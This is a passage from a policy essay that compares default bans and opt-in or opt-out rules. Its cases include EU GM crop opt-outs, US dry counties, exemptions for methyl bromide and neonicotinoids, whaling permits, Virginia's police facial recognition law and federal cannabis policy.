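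If the company objects, or the state didn't ask in time, the state can pass its own ban if it has compelling grounds, such as land use, farm policy, socioeconomic effects or keeping GM material out of other products. "Public policy" counts only alongside another ground, and no ground may conflict with the EU's environmental risk assessment. The state must send a draft to the Commission, wait 75 days before adopting it, and ensure nobody plants the crop in the meantime. A central authority can therefore prevent irreversible harm while a decision is pending without banning the activity by default.

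For crops that the EU had already authorised or was considering, states could make the simple request between 2 April and 3 October 2015. Nineteen of the 28 member states did so, according to *Two thirds of EU countries opt out of growing GMOs*, from the British farmers' union NFU. According to World Grain, the requests covered 17 whole countries and four regions: Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom.

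Monsanto, which held the authorisation for MON810, did not object. The industry association EuropaBio said in a position paper (2014) that its members were prepared to concentrate on countries where governments and farmers had shown they wanted the technology, and that some states were not commercially relevant anyway. This suggests that Monsanto had little to gain from fighting the Austrian government, because it had few potential customers there.

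In 2015 a state could opt out by making a request without giving reasons. That takes about as little effort as a formal act of government can, so the effort probably kept few states from opting out. Opting out became harder after the deadline, when, as CMS Law-Now (2015) explains, a state would need "compelling reasons" to ban an authorised crop. Reversing an opt-out is easier, because the state can ask the Commission to include its territory again without the company's consent.

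### What farmers planted afterwards

The opt-outs changed little about where farmers grew MON810. In 2012, they grew it mainly in Spain (116,306 hectares), Portugal (9,278) and the Czech Republic (3,052), with about 200 hectares each in Romania and Slovakia, according to EUbusiness. None of those five countries opted out in 2015.

Three of the five states stopped growing GM maize anyway. Romania went from 771 hectares in 2014 to 2.5 in 2015 and none in 2016, according to the French news service Inf'OGM. *Nouvelle baisse des surfaces de maïs OGM transgénique* (Noisette, 2020) reports that only Spain and Portugal have grown it since 2017. Nine states left the default permission in place, but farmers in only two of them still use it.

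The area planted with genetically modified maize has also varied a lot in Spain, where the default stayed the same. *Superficie de maíz genéticamente modificado*, from the Spanish agriculture ministry (MAPA), shows a peak of 136,962 hectares in 2013 and 107,127 in 2019. The whole EU had only 48,225 hectares in 2023 and 70,317 in 2024, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from Anses, the French food safety agency.

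A ban with opt-in would probably have led to almost the same map. Spain, the EU's largest grower (Guerrero, 2025, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*), would very likely have lifted the ban. Romania's government might not have lifted it for 771 hectares, in which case its farmers would have stopped growing GM crops a year or two earlier than they did. Portugal is harder to guess. Its farmers planted only 906 hectares in 2024, which is little reason for a parliament to start a debate about GM crops, but some of them evidently still want the seed. Small groups like this are the most likely to lose out under a default prohibition.

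### Why almost no new crops arrived

The directive was also supposed to make authorisation easier. According to its preamble, giving states a choice was "likely to improve the process". The hope was presumably that a government able to keep a crop out of its own fields would stop voting against authorising it for other states.

Many governments kept voting against authorising GM crops. In March 2017, they voted on two new maize varieties and the renewal of MON810. Sixteen states opposed the new varieties and six supported them, while 14 opposed renewing MON810 and eight supported it, according to Greens/EFA. Neither side had a qualified majority on any of them. Farmer's Weekly's *EU countries opt-out of GM crop cultivation* concludes that the Commission was back in the same position as before the opt-out.

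The EU has authorised only two GM crops for farming, MON810 maize in 1998 and a potato in 2010, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework on biosafety*. Nobody in the EU has grown the potato since 2011. MON810's authorisation had a ten-year limit and should have expired in 2008. Meunier (2024), in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, explains that the maize is still legal because Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007 and the old authorisation lasts until the Commission decides, which it has not done.

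This makes the GM case a weak test of the second premise. The EU approved no attractive crops. If it had approved a dozen, farmers in the nine states that did not opt out might have planted them before their governments had thought about it.

### One farmer, two rulings

The evidence on the burden of proof is better, because the same Italian farmer went to the EU's highest court before and after the change. Italy banned MON810 maize by decree in 2013, and the farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, planted it anyway the next year, as EUbusiness reports. The Court ruled in 2017 that Italy could not ban the maize without scientific grounds, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Italy’s GMO corn ban unlawful, European Union court rules* (2017).

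By then Italy had used the 2015 procedure to introduce a new ban. The authorities fined Fidenato for growing MON810 in breach of it and ordered him to destroy the plants, and he ended up in court again. This time he lost on the points of EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified* (2026) summarises the judgment of 5 February 2026. A state has to give reasons for a ban only if the company holding the authorisation objects, and Monsanto had not. The Court found that the procedure was proportionate and did not discriminate between farmers in different states. It also found no breach of the free movement of goods, because businesses can still import products containing the maize and consumers can still buy them.

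EU law permitted MON810 by default throughout. Before 2015, Italy needed scientific evidence of a risk to depart from that default. Afterwards, it needed no justification as long as the company did not object. Geraci's *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market* calls this a move from a "science-centric" model to "negative subsidiarity", roughly a state's right to refuse. The burden of proof can therefore change a great deal while the default stays the same.

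The procedure also gave no weight to Fidenato's objection. Only the company's refusal could have forced Italy to justify itself, and the company had little reason to refuse. Whether a penalty default draws out information therefore depends partly on whose silence counts as consent.

### Pollen and food cross borders

Since April 2017, the directive has required states that grow GM crops to take steps in border areas to keep the crops from contaminating neighbours that ban them, unless geography makes this unnecessary. States must tell the Commission what steps they take, but they don't have to measure how much GM material crosses the border, so it is hard to judge how well the requirement works.

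In any case, the test has been easy. Spain and Portugal grow the maize, and Portugal borders only Spain, so the only land border between a state that grows it and one that opted out is the border between Spain and France. Most of that border runs through the Pyrenees, so a lack of trouble there would be weak evidence about flat farmland, such as the boundary between Wallonia, which opted out, and Flanders, which did not.

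Within Spain, there is some reason to worry about permanent effects. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, grows there as a weed. Anses cites an experiment in which crosses between teosinte and MON810 produced the maize's insecticide. Its experts warn that the gene could pass through the weed into ordinary maize, though Anses does not report that this has happened. They want growers to report teosinte and the company to check it for the gene. The company says teosinte is a general farming problem and sees no need for special reporting.

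Food and animal feed are much more mobile than pollen. In April 2015, the Commission proposed letting states restrict the use of authorised GM food and feed as well. The European Parliament rejected the plan that October by 577 votes to 75. Its members feared it would damage the single market and doubted that states could enforce such bans without border checks. They also worried about livestock farms, which relied on imported GM soya. An opt-in would have had the same enforcement problem, because feed that one state allowed could still travel to its neighbours.

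### Gene-edited plants lose the opt-out

A central authority can also end local choice by changing which activities count as regulated. In June 2026, the EU adopted rules on plants made with certain new genomic techniques. These techniques change a plant's DNA at chosen points, or add genetic material that breeders could have introduced by crossing. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and the GM rules apply until then.

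The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 contains plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the number and size of its genetic changes, and its developer must obtain an official declaration. The plant is then exempt from GM law, so states can no longer use that law to ban its cultivation. All others are in category 2, including any edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. States can still opt out of growing category 2 plants.

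The Commission's original 2023 proposal would have left member states less choice. Greenpeace (2024) objected that it encroached on their power to ban GM crops. The member states then added an opt-out for category 2 to their negotiating position, along with a duty to prevent cross-border contamination (Genetic Literacy Project, *European Union takes giant leap forward toward embracing technologically-enhanced agriculture*, 2025). The final regulation keeps the opt-out.

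Removing the opt-out for category 1 has a practical argument behind it. Laboratories can't always tell an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA, so a government might struggle to prove that a farmer had broken a national ban. The seed labels and public database of category 1 plants that the regulation requires could partly solve this. Organic farmers may not use these plants for now, and states may take measures to keep them out of organic farming where necessary. But a government that simply doesn't want them grown on its territory can no longer opt out, as 19 did in 2015.

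### Dry counties and wet counties

American alcohol law allows a more direct comparison, because neighbouring states chose opposite defaults. After national Prohibition ended in December 1933, each state could make its own rules. Tennessee, Mississippi and Kansas kept statewide bans for years. When they relaxed those bans, they left some or all liquor sales illegal until local voters approved them. Arkansas legalised liquor in 1935 and let counties vote to ban it.

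The table shows the broad pattern. Some figures are approximate because many counties allow only some kinds of sale, or allow sales only in certain towns.

| State | Rule if local voters do nothing | Start of local choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | No liquor sales | 1939 | Knoxville approved liquor stores only in 1961; most of the 95 counties now allow some sales somewhere |
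| Mississippi | No liquor sales | 1966 | Some counties voted to allow sales within months; roughly a third of the 82 were still dry about 50 years later |
| Kansas | No liquor by the drink in public bars and restaurants | 1986 | About a third of the 105 counties approved it at once, roughly three-quarters within 20 years, and nearly all within about 30 |
| Arkansas | Liquor sales are legal | 1935 | 37 of the 75 counties were dry in 2014 |

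Kansas made it easy for counties to opt in at the start. In 1986 the state's voters decided on a constitutional amendment, and the result in each county also counted as that county's own decision, so a county with a majority in favour needed no second campaign. This may be one reason so many counties opted in at once.

In the mid-2010s, about half of Arkansas's counties were dry, a larger share than in neighbouring Mississippi. If the default decided the outcome, Arkansas should have had fewer. Arkansas voters also rejected a 2014 proposal to legalise alcohol sales in every county.

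This comparison can't isolate the effect of the default, because legislators chose each default with their own voters in mind, and a state with many opponents of alcohol is more likely both to start dry and to stay dry. The states also differ in how hard it is to change the rule. In Mississippi, a petition for a county vote needs signatures from 20% of the voters or 1,500 people, whichever is fewer. Arkansas requires signatures from 38% of a county's registered voters, a much higher threshold than in the 1940s. Some Arkansas counties may therefore still be dry because nobody can collect enough signatures, even if most residents would now vote to allow alcohol sales.

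A county's legal status also doesn't show how much its residents drink. Before 1966, Mississippi taxed liquor even though state law prohibited it, and people in a dry county can often drive to a wet one. Counting counties also gives a rural Kansas county of a few thousand people the same weight as one that contains a city.

Mississippi is a closer comparison because it has used both defaults at once. Beer has been legal there since the 1930s unless a county votes against it, whereas liquor is illegal unless a county votes for it. The same people vote on both, but someone who objects to whiskey may not mind beer. Any difference between the counties that allow beer and those that allow liquor could therefore be due to the drinks as much as the defaults.

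### Timing, burden of proof and final outcome

A default most clearly affects timing. A default prohibition delays an activity until someone obtains permission. At Prague airport, for example, police had to suspend face scanning until a court approved it. The length of the delay depends largely on the procedure for getting permission, and the activity's supporters may need anything from one ballot to decades of campaigning.

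A default prohibition also changes who has to make the case, but it doesn't guarantee a good case. If the centre wants error rates, costs or evidence of need, it has to require them in the conditions for opting in.

The GM crop and alcohol cases do not show that the default alone changes the final outcome where local opinion is strong, but it could still do so indirectly. In all 19 states that opted out in 2015, farmers were growing little or no GM maize, while the five countries with established growers left the permission in place. Those five governments may have favoured the crop from the start. But it may also be harder to ban something once people earn a living from it, in which case a default permission would gain supporters while a government was deciding. A default prohibition prevents that, although it may also mean that small groups like Portugal's maize growers never get to make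 their case.

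## Who grants an exception, on what terms, and who checks it

Under a default prohibition, people who want to carry on an activity have to ask for permission, and their chances depend largely on whom they have to ask. A central authority can arrange this in three ways:

- Local decision: the subunit grants exceptions alone, as US states do under the Johnson Act's ban on shipping slot machines.
- Later review: the subunit grants the exception, and a central body may examine it afterwards. The EU handles emergency pesticide permits this way.
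- Advance approval: the centre decides on each request before the activity starts.

Some laws mix them. The AI Act, for instance, leaves the opt-in to each member state but requires advance approval for each use.

Critics expect that any government that decides on its own exceptions will grant so many that the ban has little effect. Local officials hear mostly from people who want the exception, while some of the harm falls on people elsewhere. Two bans on farm chemicals are a fair test of this claim. Under both, growers depended on the chemical and the law allowed exceptions where they had no good substitute, but one ban required approval in advance and the other required only later review.

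### Methyl bromide: asking every other government

Farmers used methyl bromide, a toxic gas, to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and peppers, and millers used it to fumigate buildings. The gas also damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects that layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, apart from a few exempt uses.

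The exemption that mattered most to growers was for "critical" uses of methyl bromide. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualified only if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment.

The US government could not by itself grant this exemption to a Californian strawberry grower. The grower applied to EPA, and the government chose which requests to put forward. A committee of technical experts assessed them, and then all the parties to the treaty decided how much to allow. Only then could EPA issue a rule permitting production. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA. Under a draft handbook from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, the country making the request had the burden of proof and had to give the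 experts enough information to check it.

The resulting permissions set an amount for each country and use. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* lists the amounts that the parties agreed in July 2005, such as 7.5 tonnes for strawberry runners in Australia, 2.057 tonnes for pasta factories in Canada and 40.854 tonnes for dry-cured ham in the United States.

At first, the exemptions nearly defeated the ban anyway. The parties exempted more than 15,000 tonnes for 2005, according to figures in Down To Earth (2004). In that first year of the ban, the United States was allowed 37% of its 1991 baseline, more than the 30% the treaty had allowed developed countries in the two years before.

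After that the amounts fell every year. Between 2005 and 2009, American requests halved and the approved amount fell by slightly more than half, according to EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The other parties approved about 95% of the American request in 2005 and 86% in 2009, so most of the decline came from the United States asking for less. Growers were finding substitutes, and the government also knew it would have to justify every tonne again the following year. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

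EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* sets out critical uses for 2016, eleven years after the deadline. The United States has not asked for any since, but a few other countries have, and UNEP's list of decisions includes one for 2025.

The same treaty also has an exemption that each country administers itself. It allows countries to fumigate goods with methyl bromide to keep pests from crossing borders. Each country decides which treatments qualify, and there is no limit on the total. This use has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, while critical uses have almost disappeared. Exporters have less choice than strawberry growers, because importing countries often require fumigation, but they also don't have to justify the amount to a meeting of other governments.

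### Neonicotinoids: asking your own government

In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides (clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam) because they endanger bees. Member states could still issue 120-day emergency authorisations under Article 53 of the EU's pesticide law, without anyone else's approval.

Sugar beet growers wanted these authorisations most. They sow seeds coated with neonicotinoids, which protect young plants for about 12 weeks against aphids carrying a group of diseases called virus yellows. *What is an emergency?* (Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen, 2022) reports that Belgium issued six authorisations for spring 2019. The ban had little effect on Belgian beet growing, since the paper found that 99% of production used neonicotinoids.

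Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, counted at least 67 emergency authorisations across the EU for outdoor use of the three chemicals since the ban took effect (*Loophole keeps bee-killing pesticides in widespread use, two years after EU ban*).

Epstein and colleagues argue that these were not emergencies, because something farmers expect every year can't be a special circumstance. Belgium itself described severe outbreaks of virus yellows as "a near certainty" in its paperwork. Epstein and colleagues add that growers coat and sow the seed before anyone knows whether aphids will reach a particular field. They compare this to Florida's building codes, which prepare for hurricanes but are not emergency measures.

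A Belgian growers' association read the law differently, arguing that an emergency is any danger that farmers can't contain by other reasonable means, however predictable. The wording gives this reading some support, because the EU's 1991 pesticide law required an "unforeseeable" danger and the current Article 53 no longer contains that word, although its title refers to "emergency situations". Growers also had a practical point, since a few aphids can infect a field and treatment after they appear may be too late. Sprays also take several applications and often miss insects hidden on the leaves. But if the association is right, Europe could treat aphids as an emergency indefinitely.

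The central review settled little. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first examined authorisations that seven states had issued in 2017, under an earlier and narrower ban. According to EFSA's *Neonicotinoids*, the reviews, published in 2018, considered only whether each authorisation was justified, not what the state had done to protect bees. In February 2020, more than two years after farmers had harvested the 2017 crops, the Commission used its veto to forbid Lithuania and Romania to repeat some of their authorisations.

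EFSA later assessed 17 authorisations for sugar beet that 11 states had issued for 2020 and 2021. It found them all justified, either because farmers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. At least for beet, this finding by the EU's own scientists counts against PAN Europe (2023), a campaign group that accuses member states of abusing a loophole even though less toxic methods exist. But if reviewers check only whether farmers have a good substitute, they will approve the same exception every year until somebody invents one, and a state that can count on approval has little reason to push for a substitute.

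The authorisations ended because of a lawsuit. Two environmental groups and a beekeeper challenged Belgium's authorisations, and the Belgian Council of State referred the case, C-162/21, to the Court of Justice. In January 2023 the Court ruled that Article 53 does not let a state authorise treating seeds with a product, or selling and using the treated seeds, where the EU has expressly banned that use. It therefore didn't need to decide whether a yearly aphid problem is an emergency.

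France had been preparing an exemption for the 2023 beet crop but dropped it within days and promised to compensate growers for losses. In May its highest administrative court found the French exemptions for 2021 and 2022 unlawful as well. The ruling doesn't stop states from issuing emergency authorisations for pesticides that the EU has never expressly banned, and it left room for argument about chemicals whose approval had simply expired.

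### The two programmes compared

The table lines up the two bans by growing season. The American figures are percentages of the 1991 baseline.

| Season after the ban | Methyl bromide in the US, requested and approved | Neonicotinoids in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2005: 39% requested, 37% approved | 2019: Belgium alone issues six authorisations |
| Second | 2006: 35% requested, 32% approved | 2020: at least 67 authorisations across the EU since the ban |
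| Third | 2007: 29% requested, 26% approved | 2021: EFSA reviews 17 authorisations for beet from 2020 and 2021 and finds all of them justified |
| Fourth | 2008: 23% requested, 21% approved | 2022: France and other states still issue authorisations |
| Fifth | 2009: 19.5% requested, 16.7% approved | 2023: the Court rules against such authorisations |

The European column counts permits, and one permit may cover a few fields or a whole national crop, so the column can't show whether use rose or fell. That is partly because Article 53 requires only a notification, whereas the treaty parties had to agree on tonnes, so those amounts are known.

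The comparison supports the critics, with some reservations. Methyl bromide users may simply have had better substitutes on the way. Both programmes also began with very generous exceptions. Advance approval mattered mainly in later years, when each year's request had to be smaller than the last to look credible.

### Whaling permits

Japan's whaling programme is a clearer example of a government approving its own exception. The whaling convention of 1946 lets each country issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research, even while a moratorium forbids commercial whaling. Other countries' scientists may comment on a permit, but they can't stop it.

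Japan planned to catch about 850 minke whales and up to 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year in the Antarctic under scientific research permits. Australia sued, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice held by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", because the programme's design did not fit its stated aims. For example, the size of the planned catch was hard to explain, and the programme had produced little published research. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

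Japan did so, but it started a smaller research programme in 2015 under new permits it issued itself. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A court can strike down a badly justified permit, but the government can then write a better justification or leave the agreement. A member state can't leave the EU over beet seeds nearly as easily, and an American county can't leave its state.

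### City councils and police equipment

Several American cities require their police to get the city council's approval before buying surveillance equipment, under laws that campaigners call Community Control Over Police Surveillance ordinances. This is advance approval on a small scale, with the council as the central authority and the police department as the applicant.

Local police surveillance laws require the police to disclose the technology they use, allow residents to comment before it is deployed, and give the local legislature oversight, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020). They do not usually forbid any technology outright. New America, a think tank that campaigned for such laws, counted 14 cities with one by September 2020, including Seattle, Nashville and San Francisco. The count includes New York City, even though its law makes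 police publish their policies without requiring a council vote.

There does not seem to be a published count of how often councils refuse police requests, and even a good count would be hard to interpret. If a council approves everything, its members may be approving requests without scrutiny, or the police may ask only for what they expect to get. A high approval rate can also hide a decline in requests. The parties to the Montreal Protocol approved around nine-tenths of the American requests for methyl bromide exemptions while those requests were shrinking fast.

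A city council is also less independent of its police than a foreign government is of Californian strawberry growers, because its members fund the department and face voters who want crimes solved. But the cameras will film those same voters, so both the benefits and much of the harm fall on the council's own electorate. That makes the council a better judge than a government deciding about harm to its neighbours.

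In 2026 such ordinances remain in force in a number of cities, but San Francisco has loosened its own. In March 2024 its voters passed Proposition E, which lets police start using a new surveillance technology without the advance approval previously required, as long as they submit a policy for it to the city's legislature for review within a year.

Some states require a judge's approval instead. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses of facial recognition, such as continuous surveillance or real-time identification (Congressional Research Service, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). A judge decides one case at a time and can't easily consider whether the city should own the system.

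### Virginia bans, permits and bans again

Virginia has tried a statewide default prohibition on police facial recognition. A 2021 law barred local and campus police, but not the State Police, from buying or deploying the technology unless a statute expressly authorised it (VPAP, *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies, etc*, 2021).

The legislature passed such a statute a year later. Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) let any local department use the technology for 14 purposes, from identifying a suspect to checking whether somebody had obtained a driving licence under a false name. The list was long, but the statute also set firm limits:

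- The software had to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a federal test, with little difference between demographic groups.
- Police could not track an identified person through public places in real time or build a face database from live video.
- A match could not serve as grounds for a search or arrest warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence.
- An operator who searched for an unauthorised purpose committed a crime.

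Scott Surovell, the senator behind the bill, said police could use a match to develop leads but would need corroborating evidence before applying for a warrant (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Each department decided for itself whether to start. It had to adopt a policy at least as strict as the State Police model and give its city or county government 30 days' notice before buying a system, but it didn't need that government's consent. Oversight came afterwards, through annual public reports and a state review due in November 2025.

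Self-granted exceptions don't always undermine the prohibition. Virginia's police hardly used their freedom to grant themselves exceptions. No department reported any use in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The State Police had a system but reported no searches and gave it up in March 2024.

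This puzzled the department, so it surveyed local and campus forces and got 154 usable replies. Of these, 151 said they had not used the technology. Among those that had never considered it, 67 cited a lack of money, 57 had no particular reason and 37 lacked staff. Only eight mentioned difficulty complying with the state's policy or reporting rules.

The other three had used it but hadn't reported it. Two said reporting would have jeopardised ongoing investigations, which the law accepts as a reason to withhold data. The third did not know it had to report. The survey relied on departments' own accounts, and 35 of the 199 it contacted didn't answer, so the true number may be higher.

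The contrast between Belgian beet and Virginian facial recognition suggests that self-judgement is most dangerous where people already depend on the activity. Nearly all Belgian growers were using neonicotinoids and stood to lose part of their harvest without them. Most Virginian departments had never had facial recognition and would have had to find the money for it. Established use may also have mattered with GM maize, since no country with established growers opted out.

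The 2022 statute was set to expire on 1 July 2026. Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, lists it among the laws expiring this year. Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 ban came back for campus police on that date. The 2022 statute also amended the section on local police, so the ban should apply to them again.

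The expiry seems to have had the opposite effect for the State Police. The 2021 ban never covered them, and the section of the Code of Virginia that limited their use of the technology was also due to lapse on 1 July. They may now face fewer specific restrictions than before, although other laws still apply and, at the last report, they no longer had a system. A drafter who adds an expiry date needs to check which rules will apply to each group afterward.

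### Which conditions work

An expiry date makes the applicant ask again, which helps only if the request might be refused. Critical-use exemptions ran year by year, and American growers had to persuade other governments each time. Neonicotinoid authorisations expired after 120 days, but the same ministry could issue another before the next sowing. In Virginia the permission ended when it expired, because continuing it required a new statute. Short permits are therefore a weak check when the subunit can renew them itself.

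The cases support a cap on total use more strongly than any other condition. The treaty parties set an amount for each country and use, and everyone could see whether the next year's amount was lower. Article 53 allows "limited and controlled use" but gives no number, and use on Belgian beet was still nearly universal. A cap does require something countable. Tonnes of gas are easy to count, and a cap on face searches or camera-hours is at least possible, but it's harder to say what to count for an activity such as giving medical advice.

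Reporting has a mixed record. Virginia's annual reports on facial recognition omitted all three known users, and state officials had so little data that they made no recommendations. New Orleans had a worse failure. Its 2022 ordinance allowed police to request facial recognition searches only for particular suspects in violent crimes and required reports to the council. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, and the council had not learned of the alerts from the required reports.

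Virginia's experience with automatic licence plate readers is more encouraging. The state's crime commission surveys police every year. Between the last two surveys, the number of agencies that said they had no policy fell from 26 to 6, and the number keeping data for longer than 21 days fell from 33 to 7 (Cline 2026, *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns*). More agencies answered the second survey, so a change in who replied doesn't easily explain the fall. But the agencies supplied these answers themselves, and the commission's staff could not tell whether the agencies fully complied with the law. Reports are more useful when an official follows up on missing ones and can inspect the records.

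Revocation means withdrawing an exception before it expires. It works for a standing permission, such as a brothel licence or a whaling programme that would otherwise run for years. It is nearly useless for insecticide-coated seed, because the insecticide is already in the ground by the time a review begins.

The Commission can stop member states from repeating pesticide authorisations, but it has used this central veto late and only against Lithuania and Romania. Each time, it has to collect evidence and confront a national government. Advance approval shifts the work to the state, because an exception cannot take effect until the state has made its case.

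In both the pesticide and whaling cases, the decisive challenge came from an outsider with a right to sue. Belgium had no reason to challenge its own pesticide authorisations, and the Commission hadn't stopped them. Giving affected people and neighbouring governments a right to challenge an exception in court may therefore be as useful as adding another reporting duty. But court challenges can be slow, and growers sowed treated beet for four seasons before the Court ruled.

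### When approval is too strict

The usual objection to a strict gatekeeper is that it also blocks exceptions people need. American growers facing the loss of methyl bromide said they might have to rely on costlier and less effective treatments, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but some treaty parties still wanted a quick, complete ban. Nobody counts the harvests lost because growers never applied for an exception or waited three years for a decision.

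One study that Epstein and colleagues cite found that treated sugar beet seeds raised sugar yields in infested areas by 7% on average compared with using no insecticide. A French industry institute reported much larger losses to virus yellows, between 19% and 36% depending on the region, in 2017. In 2020, after France had introduced its own ban, the disease cut the national beet harvest by roughly 30%, and a year like that can ruin an individual farm. Parliament made exemptions possible again that autumn.

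Epstein and colleagues answer that the state should compensate growers instead of lifting the ban, because money can make up for lost beet more easily than for lost bees. France did this in 2023. Compensation works well when the loss is financial and small enough for a government to cover. It doesn't help when the blocked use would have saved a life, which is why the AI Act lets police start a live search before they have approval if there is a genuine emergency.

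Strict conditions can also put off people whose use would have been acceptable. One Virginia police department wrote that the rules were a moving target and that "I will not expend tax dollars on unknown moves by the legislature". Few departments gave this kind of reason, but an expiry date does make investing in equipment risky, especially for small forces with small budgets.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that needs methyl bromide in an emergency can use up to 20 tonnes after only notifying the treaty's secretariat. Experts then assess whether the use was justified, and the parties can give guidance for future emergencies. This lets a government act at once on its own judgement, but the limit is small enough that a bad judgement can't undo the ban.

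## When a ban has no legal opt-in: cannabis and hemp in the United States

Unlike Californian strawberry growers who needed methyl bromide, American states that wanted to permit marijuana spent more than fifty years with no way to apply for an exemption. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main federal drug law, has no clause that lets a state lift the ban. Yet 40 states have legalised medical marijuana, and about half of all states also let adults use it recreationally. Until 2026 all of them relied on a tolerated exception, and the problems with that arrangement give some idea of how useful a legal opt-in is. Hemp, which is the same plant with very little THC (the main intoxicating ingredient), got a legal opt-in in 2014 but ran into different problems.

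### How a drug gets its schedule

The Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted way to use them safely under medical supervision. Congress put marijuana there in 1970, alongside heroin. Doctors can't prescribe Schedule I drugs. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes*, the classification generally limited marijuana to tightly controlled research. Drugs in the other four schedules have an accepted medical use, and the rules loosen as the risk of abuse and dependence falls. For example, cocaine is in Schedule II and ketamine is in Schedule III.

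To move a drug to a different schedule, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) normally asks the federal health department for a scientific evaluation, publishes a proposal and offers a hearing. DEA makes the final decision, but it rarely departs from the health department's advice. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) reports that federal auditors found the two in agreement in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision. Anyone, including a state, can petition for a change, but states have no vote in the decision.

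The schedule applies nationwide, regardless of state law. Growing 1,000 marijuana plants carries a federal minimum sentence of ten years, and a state-licensed recreational farm may have many more plants than that.

State programmes indirectly influenced the federal assessment of marijuana. In 2023 the health department recommended moving the drug to Schedule III, partly because thousands of doctors were already recommending it under those programmes. The department also found that marijuana ranked lowest or nearly lowest among the drugs compared on several measures of harm, including overdose deaths, while heroin, oxycodone and cocaine typically ranked highest.

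### Why states could legalise anyway

Congress can ban marijuana throughout the country, but it can't make the states help enforce the ban. In Gonzales v. Raich (2005), the Supreme Court held that the federal ban covered even patients who grew a few plants at home for medical use that California allowed. But under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or state officials to carry out a federal programme. In 1997, the Court used this rule to free local sheriffs from a federal duty to run background checks on gun buyers.

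The Court restated the rule in Murphy v. NCAA (2018), a case about sports betting. A 1992 federal law forbade states to authorise it, and New Jersey wanted to repeal its ban. The law's defenders argued that it didn't order New Jersey to do anything. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a ban and forbidding it to repeal one, and struck the law down.

A state can therefore repeal its own marijuana laws and tell its police to leave users alone. The federal ban still applies, but state and local police make nearly all marijuana arrests, and the DEA has only a few thousand agents.

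A state that licenses cannabis shops goes further than one that only repeals its ban, because it authorises people to commit a federal crime. Nebraska and Oklahoma made this argument in 2014, when they asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's licensing system. The Court declined to hear the case, so it did not rule on the argument.

Congress can also put pressure on states by attaching conditions to federal money, as it did in the 1980s when it withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. It has never done this to stop states from legalising marijuana. Unlike Congress, the EU can give its member states direct orders. The AI Act requires them to set penalties and appoint authorities to enforce its bans, so a member state can't lawfully stand aside as Colorado did.

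### A memo and a spending rule

Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational marijuana in 2012, and the Justice Department had to decide how to treat shops that would openly break federal law. In August 2013, Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum telling them to concentrate on eight priorities, including keeping marijuana away from children, denying revenue to gangs and cartels, and stopping the drug from leaving states that allowed it. He said they should normally leave enforcement to states that had strong and effective regulatory systems.

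The memorandum resembled a list of conditions for an opt-in, but it didn't have the legal force of one. It gave nobody a defence in court. It set no figure for how much marijuana could leave a state before federal agents stepped in, and it didn't require states to report anything. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not documented how it was monitoring the effects of legalisation. A state couldn't apply for approval, so it couldn't find out whether its rules were good enough.

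Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memorandum in January 2018 and let each federal prosecutor decide whether to bring cases. No general crackdown on licensed shops followed. Vermont legalised possession that same month, and Michigan's voters approved a recreational market in November. By then, state-licensed businesses employed many voters and paid a lot of tax, which probably protected them better than the memorandum had.

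Medical programmes have had firmer protection. Since December 2014, Congress has repeatedly added a rider to the Justice Department's funding law that forbids the department to spend money on preventing states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. A federal appeals court ruled in United States v. McIntosh (2016) that the rider blocks prosecutions of people who fully comply with those laws. But the judges warned that it doesn't make their conduct legal, and that if Congress let it lapse, prosecutors could charge people for sales they had made while it was in force.

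The rider doesn't cover recreational sales, which still depend on the attitude of whoever runs the Justice Department. Todd Blanche, who ran it in October 2026, said he was not trying to "micromanage" state marijuana laws (Angell, 2026, *DEA judge rejects cannabis rescheduling opponents' request for delay*).

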